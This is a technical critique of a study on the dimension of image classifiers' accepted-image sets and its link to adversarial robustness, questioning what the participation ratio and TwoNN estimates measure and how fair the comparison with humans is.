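The size of the set matters as much as its dimension, though. If R is only 1, a set with 3,060 dimensions has a squared distance of about 468, almost the same as the large set with 250 dimensions. The model also predicts little benefit from reducing the dimension further, since going from 250 dimensions to 20 raises the squared distance only from 470 to 509. If the model were right, a network whose set had more than ten times the human-like dimension could be nearly as far from random images as a network with the human-like dimension.

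Under the model, the squared distance cannot exceed D/6 = 512, but the largest measured values were about 600. The search may have missed the nearest points in the set, and Salvatore and colleagues describe the measured distances as upper bounds.

### What the dimensions measure

If a network's output changes continuously and it gives some image a confidence of 95%, every sufficiently small change to that image leaves the confidence above 90%. The set therefore contains a small ball with all 3,072 dimensions, so its intrinsic dimension is 3,072. This holds for even the most robust network, so values such as 3,060 and 250 describe how widely and evenly the samples spread, not the dimension of the set.

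The starting images strongly influence that spread. For an ordinary network, the participation ratio of 3,060 is nearly what pure noise would give, and the short distances show that the samples hardly moved from their starting points. Their spatial frequencies also matched those of noise. The ratio in this case therefore mostly describes the random starting images.

In an informal reply to the study, a blogger started from images of a single uniform colour instead of noise. The participation ratio fell to about 3 and the TwoNN estimate to about 13. A uniform colour image has only three free values (red, green and blue), so the participation ratio again seems to match the dimension of the starting images. The experiment was quick and the post calls for more careful work, but its result is what one would expect from the short distances.

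Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances to the accepted set from photographs of other classes. These were slightly shorter than the distances from noise, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it doesn't show that the dimension would stay the same.

The distances are better evidence than the dimensions. They show that, for an ordinary network, almost any random image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. But a set can come close to every image while filling little of pixel space, as in the blogger's example of thin tubes that wind through the whole space. Accepted sets for different classes cannot overlap at a 90% threshold, so the ten CIFAR-10 classes can each fill at most a tenth of the space on average. A more direct test of the claim about volume would be to feed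 unmodified random images to the network and count how many it accepts for each class.

The TwoNN estimates also have problems. They were still rising with a million samples, so their absolute values mean little. Salvatore and colleagues expect the order of the networks to stay the same with more data. However, the paper lists estimates above 2,000 for three classes of robust networks whose participation ratios were between 133 and 307. For a less robust network, it lists an estimate of at least 295 for a class with a ratio of 1,397. Unless some of these values are misprints, the two measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders.

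### Does a wide spread cause vulnerability?

The correlation with robust accuracy may have a simpler explanation. A robust network, by definition, changes its answer only after larger changes to the image, so the samples have to move further before the network gives the required answer. Long movements in shared directions lower the participation ratio even if the samples keep all their original noise.

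Suppose the search starts from uniform random pixels between 0 and 1, which have a total variance of 256 spread evenly over 3,072 directions, and adds a variance of 600 spread evenly over 50 of those directions. The participation ratio drops to about 100, although the samples still vary at least as much as before in every direction. A lower ratio and a longer distance would then both follow from robustness, so the study's two predictions would not be independent tests of its hypothesis.

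The confidence threshold adds to this effect. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered it to 80%, but robust networks typically classify photographs correctly with only 60% to 70% confidence, while ordinary networks often reach at least 85%. The threshold therefore excludes many real photographs from a robust network's perceptual manifold, and the search has to find more extreme images than it does for an ordinary network. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on real photographs would make the comparison fairer.

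The disc classifier shows that networks with the same spread can differ greatly in robustness. Raising K from 0.1 to 10 reduces the L2 change needed to fool it by a factor of about 90. Its participation ratio would be close to 784, the full dimension of pixel space, for both values, because the search changes the starting noise in essentially one direction. Real networks are more complicated, and their spread may still be a useful sign of robustness. To show that spread affects robustness, researchers would have to reduce spread by some means other than adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

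### The images that people accept

The comparison with people has a similar problem, because it uses photographs to represent everything that people would recognize. People also recognize cats in drawings, silhouettes and noisy pictures, none of which are in the photograph datasets. Because people still recognize an image after faint pixel noise is added, the set of images they recognize has all D dimensions, as the first section explained.

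Even the participation ratio is much higher for noisy photographs. If the ratio for CIFAR-10 photographs is 10, adding independent noise with the same total variance raises it to about 40. The blogger made images that people could still recognize, partly by surrounding the object with strong noise, and reports that both estimators gave about 250 for them. That is as high as the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

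People do not see a cat in static, while an ordinary network can assign over 90% confidence to "cat" for a slightly altered image of static. This difference exists however researchers measure dimension. To measure its size fairly, they could start from the same photographs for people and networks, add noise or other changes in the same way, and measure the spread of the images that each still recognizes.
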